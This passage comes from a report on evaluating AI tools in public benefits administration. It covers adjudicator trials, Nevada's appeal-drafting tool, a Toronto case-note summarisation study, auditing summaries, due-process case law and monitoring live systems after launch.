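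The trial used 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Eight adjudicators handled about ten claims a week, with the tool one week and without it the next. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. One adjudicator left midway after a promotion, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800. Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, choosing the one they would rather send without knowing who or what had written either.

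The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, and chance alone would usually produce a larger difference. With so few adjudicators, the margin is wide, perhaps 30 to 50 seconds either way, but even the favorable end is a saving of under a minute. Adjudicators finished some easy claims faster, but on complicated ones, editing the draft used up the time they had saved.

Questionnaires also grew from 3.8 to 4.3 questions, which means more work for the people who have to answer them. In 750 comparisons, the reviewers showed no measurable preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

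All eight adjudicators still called it useful, and six said they would use it regularly, although only half thought it saved them time, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought it.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

The reviewers also judged the questionnaires the department had sent when it first handled the claims, and questionnaires the model had drafted that nobody had edited.

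| First questionnaire | Second questionnaire | Preferred first | Preferred second | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Originally sent | 54% | 31% | 90 |
| Adjudicator in the trial, no tool | Originally sent | 56% | 26% | 105 |

Without the model, the adjudicators in the trial beat the old questionnaires by slightly more than the margin in the first row, so that row does not show that the model writes better questions than the department's staff. Something other than the tool had improved the work. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations: the eight adjudicators may have been better than average, they had no backlog, and people often take more care when they know they are in a study. An agency that introduced a tool and compared new files with old ones would credit the software with the whole improvement.

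The paper is too generous in concluding that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, because reviewers who compared the two directly preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts. The 54 to 31 result is also shaky, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The old questionnaires are still useful for showing what staff write under a real backlog. A hurried adjudicator who sent the model's draft almost unchanged might well ask claimants better questions than they get now. The trial didn't test this because its adjudicators weren't hurried. The department could alternate weeks with and without the tool in live work, then compare the rounds of questions, the days until a determination and the decisions that judges reverse on appeal.

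The most hopeful finding is that two adjudicators whose unaided drafts usually lost to their colleagues' drafts closed that gap when they used the tool. With it they asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Both said that the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed.

If this finding holds up, the tool would make a claimant's result depend less on which adjudicator gets the file. The evidence so far comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answer to a survey question after the trial. The paper suggests that the tool may help less experienced staff, but the researchers did not sort adjudicators by experience. In a follow-up, researchers should use past quality scores to identify, before the trial, the staff they expect to benefit.

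The adjudicators sent 22 percent of the model's drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that staff neither trusted the tool too much nor ignored it. Editing shows that adjudicators read the drafts, but not that they would notice a missing question. An agency could test this by removing an important question from some drafts and counting how many adjudicators put it back.

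### Nevada's appeals tool

Nevada's tool goes further by proposing the outcome. The state's employment department, DETR, built it with Google for appeals over unemployment benefits. An appeals referee, the official who decides these cases, hears both sides by video. The tool then reads the transcript and documents, looks up relevant law and drafts a ruling for the referee to check and sign. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, it searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals.

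Nevada officials described their AI tool for drafting unemployment appeal decisions as a success well before it was ready. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department's chief information officer said that the tool drafted a decision in two minutes and that the referee needed three to five more to check it. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported 99.99 percent accuracy, which the department would have needed about 30,000 test cases without a mistake to show. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claimed that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent but gave no accuracy figure.

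In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the rollout was only then beginning because the tool had been less accurate than the department wanted. In tests on old appeals, it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had not drawn on all the documents in a case. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems. The state does not appear to have published any results since the launch.

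A document the model missed is harder to catch than a legal error. A referee can find a legal error by looking up the citation, but nothing in a fluent draft shows that the model never read a doctor's note. Having heard the case in person helps, but some hearings last five hours and produce a transcript of roughly 45,000 words, which takes about three hours to read. The referee can't reread that during a short review, so has to check the draft against memory or notes.

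A department spokesperson now puts the review at 10 to 30 minutes, on top of five minutes for the draft, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes per case. A referee can write the simplest rulings unaided in 10 to 15 minutes, so the tool saves no time on those and may take longer. It would save 75 percent only on cases that used to take at least an hour, or at least two hours and 20 minutes if the review takes the full 30 minutes. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argues in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that referees will feel pressure to approve drafts, since anyone who keeps rejecting them slows down a process designed for speed. Besides logging how often referees depart from the draft, the department could time each review.

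### What 90 percent means across 10,000 appeals

Nevada's contract with Google required the tool's decisions to be correct 90 percent of the time, as judged by state workers. In the summer of 2024, the state had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. At 90 percent, the tool would draft the wrong decision in more than 1,000 of them.

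How many of those become wrong rulings depends on the referees. If they corrected nine in ten, 100 would remain. If they accepted wrong drafts about as often as the Los Angeles caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions, around 500 would remain. Referees know the law better than those caseworkers and have heard the evidence, so the real figure is probably below 500. Referees also make mistakes without the tool, and unless it is known how many, nobody can say whether the tool would increase or reduce the number of wrong rulings.

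Sample size matters too. If the 90 percent came from 100 test appeals, the true number of wrong drafts could be anywhere from about 550 to 1,700 in 10,000.

A single success rate can also hide which side the errors fall on. Suppose the original decision should stand in 80 of every 100 appeals. A program that always upheld the decision would score 80 percent. A tool could score 90 percent by getting all 80 of those appeals right and only half of the other 20, so half of the people who should win would get a draft saying they had lost. Agencies should set separate standards for appeals that should succeed and appeals that should fail, and for appeals by claimants and appeals by employers.

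Nevada left it to state workers to decide what counts as correct, and much depends on how they decide.

- If they see the tool's draft before making up their minds, they will tend to agree with anything reasonable. Two referees should decide each test case separately, without the draft, and settle their disagreements before anyone scores the tool.
- If they compare the draft with the original ruling, the tool gains credit for repeating old mistakes and loses it for correcting them.
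- If the test appeals are also in the database that the tool searches, it may simply find the old ruling. The department should remove them before testing.
- If they grade only the outcome, a ruling that cites the wrong law can pass. Sewell noted that these decisions can end up in court, where the reasons matter as well as the result.

If the department adds new rulings to the database of earlier appeals after launch, a wrong draft that a referee signs could become material for later drafts. Rulings written with the tool should stay out of the database until someone has reviewed them independently.

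### What a model missed in Toronto's case notes

Summaries carry less authority than draft rulings, but officials who rely on a summary may never see what it left out. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a child welfare agency in Toronto whose caseworkers write a note after each contact with a family. Each family has a plan that lists activities, such as attending counselling. The researchers used Llama 3.1, another small open model that ran on their own computers, to summarise each note and then determine whether the summary showed work on a given activity.

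One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 families and answered the same question, consulting two colleagues at the agency when in doubt. The table compares the model's answers with hers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Time the family spent with the agency | Kappa | Relevant notes missed | Irrelevant notes counted as relevant |
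|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 13.5% | 26.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 13.5% | 32.4% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 14.6% | 47.0% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 13.4% | 38.2% |

These rates imply that the model missed about 430 relevant notes, including seven or eight in each of the 25 longest cases. The study scored only the final yes or no, so it can't show whether the summary dropped a fact or the model failed to see what the fact meant.

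Many of the misses came from local shorthand. One caseworker wrote that a mother was in a hospital, identified by its initials, and that staff had put her on a "Form 1", which in Ontario allows a doctor to hold someone for psychiatric assessment. The family's plan concerned mental health treatment, but the model did not connect the note to it. A newer model would probably recognize "Form 1", but it still wouldn't recognize every abbreviation that one office uses, so agencies should supply a glossary and test with notes full of shorthand.

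The false alarms had other causes. Phrases such as "safety plan" have a specific meaning in child welfare, but the model matched them to any mention of safety. The researchers had also replaced people's names with labels to protect privacy, so when the plan required one parent to do something, the model accepted the same action by anyone. If an agency strips names from a benefits file before summarising it, the summary may likewise confuse the claimant's earnings with her son's.

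Moon and colleagues also found that new problems arose in the longest cases that the plan did not mention, such as a parent being placed under house arrest and no longer being able to visit the child. Even a perfectly accurate model can miss the most important event in the file if it looks only for progress on the plan, because it can correctly mark the note as irrelevant. Similarly, a disability review that asks only about the back injury in the original claim could miss a cancer diagnosis added to the file later. A summary should therefore always have a section for anything new or unexpected.

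Some notes had no clear answer. One plan called for a family mediator, but the parents quarrelled so much that the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating herself. Managers and frontline staff could disagree about whether that counted as work on the plan. An auditor who finds such a disagreement should record the note as unclear and leave it out of the model's error rate.

### Auditing a summary

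Suppose a doctor writes this letter in support of a disability claim:

> Ms R says she can usually walk about 50 metres, but on three or four days a week she can't leave the house. I suspect multiple sclerosis and have asked for a scan. Her sister washes her hair.

The model summarises it as "Ms R has multiple sclerosis. She can walk 50 metres and washes without help." This summary reads well but contains all four faults an audit needs to look for.

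| Fault | In the summary | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about bad days | Can't leave the house three or four days a week |
| Addition | "washes without help" | Her sister washes her hair |
| Changed certainty | "has multiple sclerosis" | The doctor suspects it and has asked for a scan |
| Misleading source link | "can walk 50 metres" links to those words | The same sentence goes on to describe the bad days |

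The omission and the addition could lead to Ms R losing her award. The false certainty seems to help her, but if the scan is clear, the file will make it look as if she claimed a disease she doesn't have.

An auditor can check for these faults in the following order.

1. **Omissions.** Someone who knows the benefit reads the whole file before seeing the summary and lists every fact that could change the decision. They then count how many of those facts the summary includes, keeping a separate count for facts that help the claimant. Reading the summary first would hide the gaps, because it would shape what the auditor looked for.
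2. **Additions.** The auditor now works in the other direction and looks for support in the file for each statement in the summary. Sums, dates and names need particular care, as does any statement that joins facts from two documents.
3. **Changed certainty.** For each statement, the auditor checks who said it, how sure they were and when. "The employer says she slept on shift" must not become "she slept on shift". An old diagnosis must not appear as a current one.
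4. **Source links.** The auditor opens every link and reads the text around the passage as well as the passage itself. Software should also list the documents that no link points to. Such a list might have exposed the missing documents in Nevada's tests early on.

Fifty files with about a dozen important facts each would give about 600 facts to check. If the model leaves out 5 percent of them, the auditors will find about 30 omissions, enough to estimate the rate to within two or three percentage points. At least half of the files should be long, given what happened in Toronto. The auditors can reuse the same files, with the claimant's gender swapped, for the paired test described earlier.

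The auditor should also check that a draft ruling cites only law that applied on the relevant date, deals with each side's main argument, and reaches an outcome that follows from its reasons. In draft questions to the parties, the auditor should look for any that take a disputed fact for granted, such as "Why did you fall asleep on your shift?"

Finally, the agency should test the reviewers as well as the tool. It can put known faults into the drafts for about 40 closed cases, mix them with sound drafts, and give officials the same time they would have on a working day. The share of faults they correct shows how much protection human review provides. The agency should keep these drafts out of live files. It should also store the model's original version of every real draft next to the one the official signed, so that anyone who later disputes the ruling can see where a mistake came in.

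## Keeping decisions open to challenge

Testing reduces mistakes but never removes them all, so every claimant needs a way to get a wrong decision corrected. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand its grounds, dispute it and have it corrected. All four parts have to work, because a claimant who couldn't understand the decision letter isn't helped by a fair hearing, and even one who understood it gains little if the hearing officer can't change the result.

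### The legal basis

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments. The official who decides must rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and must give reasons. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability insurance payments first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It applied a test that American judges still use, weighing what the person stood to lose, the risk of a wrongful loss and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government.

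European law focuses on explaining decisions. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies when an agency uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The start date of this right is open to argument. Article 113 of the Act postpones the rules that define high-risk benefits systems to December 2, 2027, but does not postpone Article 86. An agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. A claimant's lawyer could reply that lawmakers chose which sections to postpone and left out Article 86. The agency probably has the better argument, but an agency that plans to explain its decisions anyway loses nothing by starting now.

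For solely automated decisions, the GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

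The word "actually" matters because the Austrian court had noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her as not creditworthy.

### Learning that a decision was made

The Dutch state did not tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and many people in Michigan never saw the agency's messages. A notice has to reach the claimant, and it should state what the software did and who made the decision. For example, "A computer program read your bank statements. J. Ortiz made the decision" shows a claimant where to look for a mistake, unlike "We may use AI to process your claim."

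The AI Act will also require agencies to tell people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. The 2026 amendments gave agencies a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

Some harmful choices never produce a letter to the claimant. If a model puts a claim at the bottom of a queue, the claimant hears nothing. The agency can solve this by acknowledging each claim or letter it receives and giving a date by which the person should have an answer. If the date passes without one, the person has something definite to complain about.

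### Seeing the facts and the rule

The best US example is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, about Idaho's support for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor scored the person's needs on a form, and software turned the scores into a spending limit. It started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for where she lived.

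In 2011 Idaho cut people's assistance budgets, and they sued. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, the judge found that the notice listed factors that might have affected a budget but did not show which ones had affected the recipient's. An appeals court agreed in 2015 that a notice must contain enough detail for the person to prepare a defense.

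The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains that the state's third attempt failed because of a single tick box, which stated that the assessor had "observed or verified" a change. Suppose an assessor lowers a man's budget because a relative told her that he can now dress himself. She could tick the box without mentioning the relative, and he would not know whose account to dispute. The judge suggested separate boxes and a required explanation of how the assessor had verified the change. A model's summary can leave out the source in the same way with a phrase such as "records show improved mobility", so each statement needs to identify the document and the person behind it.

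A bad template can harm many people. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Florida's letters ending people's Medicaid coverage "border on the incomprehensible" (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, *Case Explainer*, 2026). She ordered the state to send roughly 500,000 people new notices that clearly explained whose coverage had ended and the financial reason (WLRN, 2026). Future letters must give more detail on income calculations and eligibility standards (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate*, 2026). The National Health Law Program, which represents the claimants, reports that an appeals court upheld the ruling in November (*Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*).

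A supplier's secrecy can also block a challenge. Idaho's assessors used a copyrighted booklet and copied its scores by hand onto worksheets, where an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing. The judge held that this violated due process, because nobody could prove a mistake in a document that the state kept out of the hearing. He said a court order limiting who saw the booklet would protect the publisher. Idaho later considered another assessment tool whose publisher also kept the manual from claimants, and a judge rejected that restriction too, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

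An agency that buys a language model should set disclosure terms in the contract. A claimant may need to see the model's instructions, the passages the system retrieved and the text the model wrote about their case, but doesn't need the model's parameters.

### Disputing the decision and getting paid meanwhile

Idaho's appeals began with a program manager, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. The state had never defined the phrase and gave no reasons to people who lost at this stage. Hearings usually took two to four hours, after many more hours of preparation. There were 859 participants who had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked a manager how the department made sure that people with nobody to help them could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The judge told the state to find each person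 a competent helper before it confirmed a cut.

If a claimant writes "that isn't my account" to a chatbot, the system should treat the message as a dispute and pass it to a person with the conversation attached. It should not defend the decision or predict whether an appeal would succeed.

Whether payments continue during an appeal depends mainly on whether the person was already receiving them. A SNAP household that appeals in time can usually keep its old benefit, but has to repay the difference if it loses. For a cut from $187 to $100 a month and a 60-day wait, the debt would be about $174. The notice should give that figure, because some people will give up the money if they fear a much larger debt. In Florida, the judge ordered the state to let people appeal while keeping their Medicaid, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026). When the dispute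 is about a debt, the agency can suspend collection.

Someone whose first application is refused has no existing payment that could continue during an appeal. An agency should therefore recheck disputed refusals within days, even if the law gives it two months for a hearing.

### Reaching a reviewer who can change the result

Idaho's hearing officers could uphold a decision or send it back to the care manager who made it. They could not raise a budget or approve a service that the care manager rejected.

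The state had previously let people request a human review of the software's figure, and reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they examined. People with inadequate budgets were more likely to ask for a review, so this percentage cannot be applied to all budgets. The state itself estimated that the tool gave too little to up to 10 or 15 percent of participants, or several hundred of about 3,600 people. The state abolished the review even though it had led to many corrections.

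A reviewer should not have taken part in the original decision, and should read the claimant's documents before seeing the model's summary or recommendation. The reviewer also needs the power to correct the data, because if a wrong fact stays in the database, the program may cut the benefit again at the next renewal.

Even winning in court may not bring a working system quickly. Idaho settled in 2016, but in 2024 the court had to appoint an official called a special master to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, which represents the claimants, says the state has still not introduced a fair system.

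### Why a model can't supply the reasons

An agency may not get the real reasons for a decision by asking the model that recommended it, because the model writes a new explanation without any record of what led to its earlier output. If it were told that a refused claim had succeeded, it could explain that result just as fluently. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is useful for finding mistakes, but the text may omit something that influenced the result, such as a claimant's dialect.

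An agency can test an explanation by changing the fact it names and running the case again several times. Suppose a model marks a claim as doubtful and gives a missing payslip as the reason. If it still marks the claim as doubtful after the payslip is added, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it no longer does, the missing payslip did affect the output, but this does not show that a missing payslip is a legal ground for refusal.

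Pasquale and Malgieri (2023) argue in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Experiments in Benefits Administration* that generative AI cannot reliably identify the grounds for refusing a benefit, because predicting the next word is different from understanding a text. They see a good case for excluding its output from official decisions entirely. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but their explanations have mainly become more convincing and are no easier to check.

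Officials also invent reasons after the fact. But an official can answer questions at a hearing, and an appeal body can overturn the decision if the reasons they signed are bad. Reasons should therefore come from the record, meaning the documents, the rule and the official's own findings. This doesn't require the total ban that Pasquale and Malgieri favour. A model can draft the letter if every fact links to a document, the amounts come from the rules program, and the official who decided confirms that the letter states their grounds.

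### What to log

The log should let a stranger reconstruct the case without asking the supplier or relying on anyone's memory. For each case, it should hold:

- **Facts.** Each fact used, the document or database it came from, and whether the claimant confirmed it.
- **Model.** The version, its instructions, the passages it retrieved with their dates, and its output before anyone edited it.
- **Rule.** The version of the rules program, the figures it received, the result and the legal provision.
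- **People.** Who opened which document and when, what they changed, and who made the determination.
- **Notice.** The exact text, how and when the agency sent it, and whether it arrived.
- **Dispute.** What the claimant said, who reviewed it, the outcome, and the correction to the underlying data.

The agency should keep the log for as long as it can reclaim money or the claimant can appeal. GOV.UK Chat keeps conversations for 12 months, which may suit general guidance but would be too short for a benefit where the agency can demand repayment years later. Logs contain health and financial details, so access should be limited and recorded. Claimants should be able to get their own file free of charge, in a form they can read.

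### The file for one denied claim

Suppose Ms Reyes, who lives alone in Texas and has no income, applies for SNAP. She has $2,900 in one bank account and uploads two monthly statements for it. Texas has a savings limit of $5,000.

| Date | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| October 5 | Application with name, address and signature |
| October 7 | Statements for August ($2,700) and September ($2,900), both for the account ending 4471 |
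| October 7 | Model lists "account 1: $2,700" and "account 2: $2,900". Nobody asks Ms Reyes to confirm |
| October 8 | Rules program adds the balances to get $5,600, compares this with $5,000 and returns "over the limit" |
| October 14 | Interview covers rent and job search, not savings |
| October 20 | Adjudicator J. Ortiz reads the summary for 40 seconds, opens neither statement and refuses the claim |
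| October 20 | Agency posts the notice, which arrives on October 23 |
| October 26 | Ms Reyes calls and says that she has only one account |
| October 27 | A supervisor opens both statements, corrects the total to $2,900 and approves the claim from October 5 |

If the notice had said only that her savings exceeded the limit, it would have stated the right rule and hidden the mistake. This one let her find it:

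> We refused your application because we counted $5,600 in savings. The Texas limit is $5,000. We counted $2,700 from your August bank statement and $2,900 from your September statement, both for the account ending 4471. A computer program read the statements, and J. Ortiz made the decision. If you had $5,000 or less, you would pass this test. If anything here is wrong, you can call this number and we will check it within three days. You can also ask for a hearing.

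Ms Reyes gets her first payment late. If she had accepted the refusal, she would have lost about $306 a month until she applied again.

Both the rule and the sum were correct, so testing the rules program would not have caught the mistake. The agency can see from the log that it could have caught the mistake by having the software reject two balances from one account, asking Ms Reyes to confirm the balances, or making the adjudicator open the statements. Staff can also search the log for every other refusal that counted an account twice, and pay people who never called.

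### Wrong advice that never becomes a decision

If someone never applies because a chatbot wrongly told them they don't qualify, they have no decision to appeal. In the United States, they usually have no other claim against the agency either.

In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a mother asked a Social Security official whether she could get a benefit. He wrongly told her no, so she didn't apply until the next year and lost some of the money. Under the agency's manual, staff were supposed to advise people to apply in writing, but the Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force and that the official's mistake did not entitle her to the lost money. In 1990 the Court also ruled against a retired Navy welder who had lost six months of disability pay after a government employee gave him outdated information about how much he could earn.

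Ho and colleagues identify two justifications for this approach. It protects public funds from officials' mistakes, and it lets Congress, rather than the courts, decide what the government pays. The main exception they found is a 1997 case in which an appeals court held the tax authority to misleading statements it had made over about a decade. Other courts have almost never followed that decision.

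A Canadian case about a private company had the opposite outcome. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, but its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the airline had been negligent and that the passenger had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded him about C$800, including interest and fees.

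*Moffatt* doesn't bind American courts, and Ho and colleagues expect them to reject similar claims against a public agency. An airline pays damages from its own money, but a welfare agency can pay only what statute allows. One could argue that a chatbot's answer is more official than a clerk's offhand remark, because the agency approved the system. No American court had ruled on this argument in a case about a government chatbot when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2025.

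Claimants probably can't enforce a behaviour specification, just as Hansen couldn't enforce the manual, so an agency that wants to be fair has to protect them in advance. In SNAP, the chatbot can offer the short form that fixes the filing date before it discusses eligibility. If the person signs the form, a wrong answer afterwards does them much less harm. The chatbot can also give each conversation a reference number and let the person save a copy. If its advice leads to an overpayment, the copy is evidence for waiving the debt where the law allows that.

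### Is evaluation itself due process?

Ho and colleagues argue that appeals alone can't satisfy due process in a system that decides thousands of claims. They read *Mathews* as also requiring an agency to measure how often its staff and software wrongly take a benefit away.

They argue partly that individual challenges rarely fix a system. Michigan later reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The federal lawsuit there was largely about the notices, so the judges never had to decide how the agency should have designed or supervised the software.

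Courts that see one case at a time may also misjudge how common an error is. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a criminal case in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction after police relied on a faulty database entry, partly because it judged that the mistake was not "systematic". The post questions how the justices could have known whether it was.

Testing should cover the old process as well as the new software. Missouri denied people food benefits for missing interviews that it had too few staff to hold. One office had a wait of more than two hours. In 2024 a federal judge ordered the state to improve and monitored its progress. Ho and colleagues warn that if only AI needs testing, agencies have a reason to keep bad manual systems. The researchers propose matching testing to the stakes and allowing small pilots with good safeguards to start sooner.

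The main objection is that a system's average accuracy can't settle an individual case. Even if the system is right 99 percent of the time, a claimant who gets a wrong decision still needs someone to listen to her, and she may be the only person who knows that two statements show the same account. A hearing also gives people a say in decisions about their own lives, which is valuable even when the agency is right. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whose work on quality control Ho and colleagues build on, himself criticised the Supreme Court for caring too much about accuracy and too little about dignity and transparency.

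Some appeals will reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, because an agency chooses its own tests but not who appeals. Sweden's social insurance agency, for example, designed a fairness test that its model could hardly fail.

Ho and colleagues don't propose abolishing hearings. They come closest to a real disagreement with supporters of individual rights over blanket rules. *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, by Martin, Surani and colleagues including Ho, opposes giving everyone the same protections, such as human review, whenever an agency uses AI, because procedures should match the risk. Lighter procedures are sensible for software that sorts letters by subject, but when an agency refuses someone money for food, the risk is high enough to justify a hearing on their view too. Gilman is more pessimistic, arguing that due process, privacy and anti-discrimination law are all inadequate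 for automated welfare.

The Idaho judge reasoned that a tool known to set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 percent of people needed both regular testing and a strong appeals process. The state had built the tool from 733 of 3,512 records after dropping many with missing or impossible data, including one with a budget of $24 million. It had never checked how many people got too little. The judge gave the state 90 days to submit plans for testing the tool, defining "health and safety", finding helpers for participants and giving them access to the assessment booklet. His order supports mandatory testing more strongly than the Michigan or Missouri cases do. But it came from a single trial judge nearly five years after the cuts, so it does not establish that an agency must test a tool before using it.

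## Checking the system after launch

A system that passes its tests in June can give wrong answers in October, when SNAP amounts change, or whenever the supplier replaces the model. Claimants also ask questions that the tests didn't cover. Staff need to keep reading the live system's output, rerun the tests after every change, and decide in advance what would make them switch the system off.

### Reading a random sample

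Ho and colleagues take the IRS help line as their model. The IRS records calls, and reviewers score a random sample for accuracy, procedure, professionalism and timeliness. They score answers about tax law separately from answers about a person's own account, and found that 89.2 percent of the account answers were accurate in 2023.

Separate scores for easy and hard questions matter because the mix of questions changes. Suppose a chatbot makes serious errors on 1 percent of easy questions and 6 percent of hard ones. If a fifth of the questions are hard, its overall serious error rate is 2 percent. If a new law raises the share of hard questions to two-fifths, the overall rate rises to 3 percent, though the chatbot is no worse at either kind.

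When a tool is meant for staff, reviewers should also record whether staff used it. In 1989 the IRS piloted software that guided phone staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21-point gain in accuracy, but GAO objected that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS did more testing.

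As in the tests before release, if 300 random cases contain no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. In a system that handles a million cases, that rate would mean serious errors for about 10,000 people.

Reviewers also need enough cases to notice when a system gets worse. Suppose the rate of serious errors has long been 2 percent and the agency wants to know if it doubles. In 500 cases, reviewers would expect about 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. Both counts vary by chance, so the agency has to choose a count that sets off an alarm. The table uses counts that would set off a false alarm no more than about one time in 20 if the error rate had not changed.

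| Cases read | Errors expected at 2% | Errors expected at 4% | Alarm at | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| 250 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 28 | 98% |

With 100 cases a month, the agency would probably miss the change in any given month. Reviewing 500 cases at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, about three-quarters of one expert's working month. If the 2 percent is an estimate from a small sample, the agency needs about 1,000 cases from before the change and 1,000 from after it to have the same chance of detecting the change as in the 500 row.

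### Denials and abandoned conversations

A purely random sample contains few refusals, which are the cases that matter most. If one case in five is a refusal, a sample of 500 includes only about 100. Reviewers should therefore read extra refusals and weight the results to match the full caseload. Suppose they find 30 errors in 300 refusals (10 percent) and two in 200 other cases (1 percent). Because refusals are only a fifth of all cases, the estimated overall error rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 percent, not the 6.4 percent they would get by pooling the 500 cases. The agency should publish the overall rate together with the 10 percent rate for refusals.

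A chatbot doesn't formally refuse anyone, so reviewers should look for conversations in which it declined to answer or the person left. Someone who leaves may have found what they needed or given up, so a reviewer can read the chatbot's last reply and mark whether a claimant could act on it. If the agency can lawfully match records, it can also check whether these people later applied.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

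Appeals are valuable because claimants bring facts that reviewers lack, and ten successful appeals with the same cause usually point to a fault in the rule, the data or the software. As a measure of accuracy they are poor. Here are two invented offices:

| Per 1,000 refusals | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 300 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 50 | 10 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 50 | 10 |
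| Appeals won | 40 | 8 |
| Share of appeals won | 40% | 40% |

Office B wrongly refuses three times as many people as Office A, but its letters are so confusing that few of them appeal. Both offices have the same overturn rate, and Office B has a fifth as many appeals, so its manager could easily believe it is doing better.

The overturn rate can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. It falls if an agency concedes its weakest cases before the hearing, and rises if claimants bring documents that the first official did not have. An agency should count conceded and withdrawn appeals and record why each appeal succeeded. A sudden drop in appeals deserves as much attention as a rise, since claimants may not be receiving their notices.

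### Rerunning the tests

Any change to a rule, a source document, the standing instructions or the model version should trigger a rerun of the tests. Replacing one page of the manual requires only the tests for the clauses that cite it, plus a fixed set covering the most harmful errors. A new model version requires all the tests, including the paired ones.

An update can break some answers without lowering the total score. If a system answers 450 of 500 questions correctly both before and after an update, the update may have fixed 20 answers and broken 20 others. An expert should read every answer that went from right to wrong, and the agency should hold back the update if any of these new errors could cause someone to lose or miss out on a benefit.

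Staff should ask each question several times. A system that gets a question wrong three times in ten has a 70 percent chance of passing if staff ask once, but only a 17 percent chance of passing five times in a row.

### Written triggers for pausing

An agency can adapt these triggers:

| What staff find | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| A reply that wrongly discourages someone from applying, and recurs when staff repeat the question | Turns off that topic the same day and sends its questions to staff |
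| 16 serious errors in a month's 500 cases | Pauses the affected topics, or the whole system if the errors have no common topic |
| An update breaks an answer that could cost someone a benefit | Keeps or restores the old version |
| A rule has changed but the documents have not | Has the system decline questions on that rule |
| An outsider reports an error that staff can reproduce | Treats it as if its own reviewers had found it |
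| Logs are missing, or reviewers are a month behind | Pauses the system, because nobody is checking it |

The first trigger requires the error to recur because a busy system will make isolated mistakes, and an agency that paused it for each one would soon ignore the rule. A recurring error is likely to keep misleading people.

The pause should happen automatically unless a senior official gives written reasons for keeping the system on, because otherwise the easiest choice is to leave it running. Pausing also requires staff who can take over the questions, so an agency that cut its phone team to pay for a chatbot may be unable to pause it.

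### MyCity

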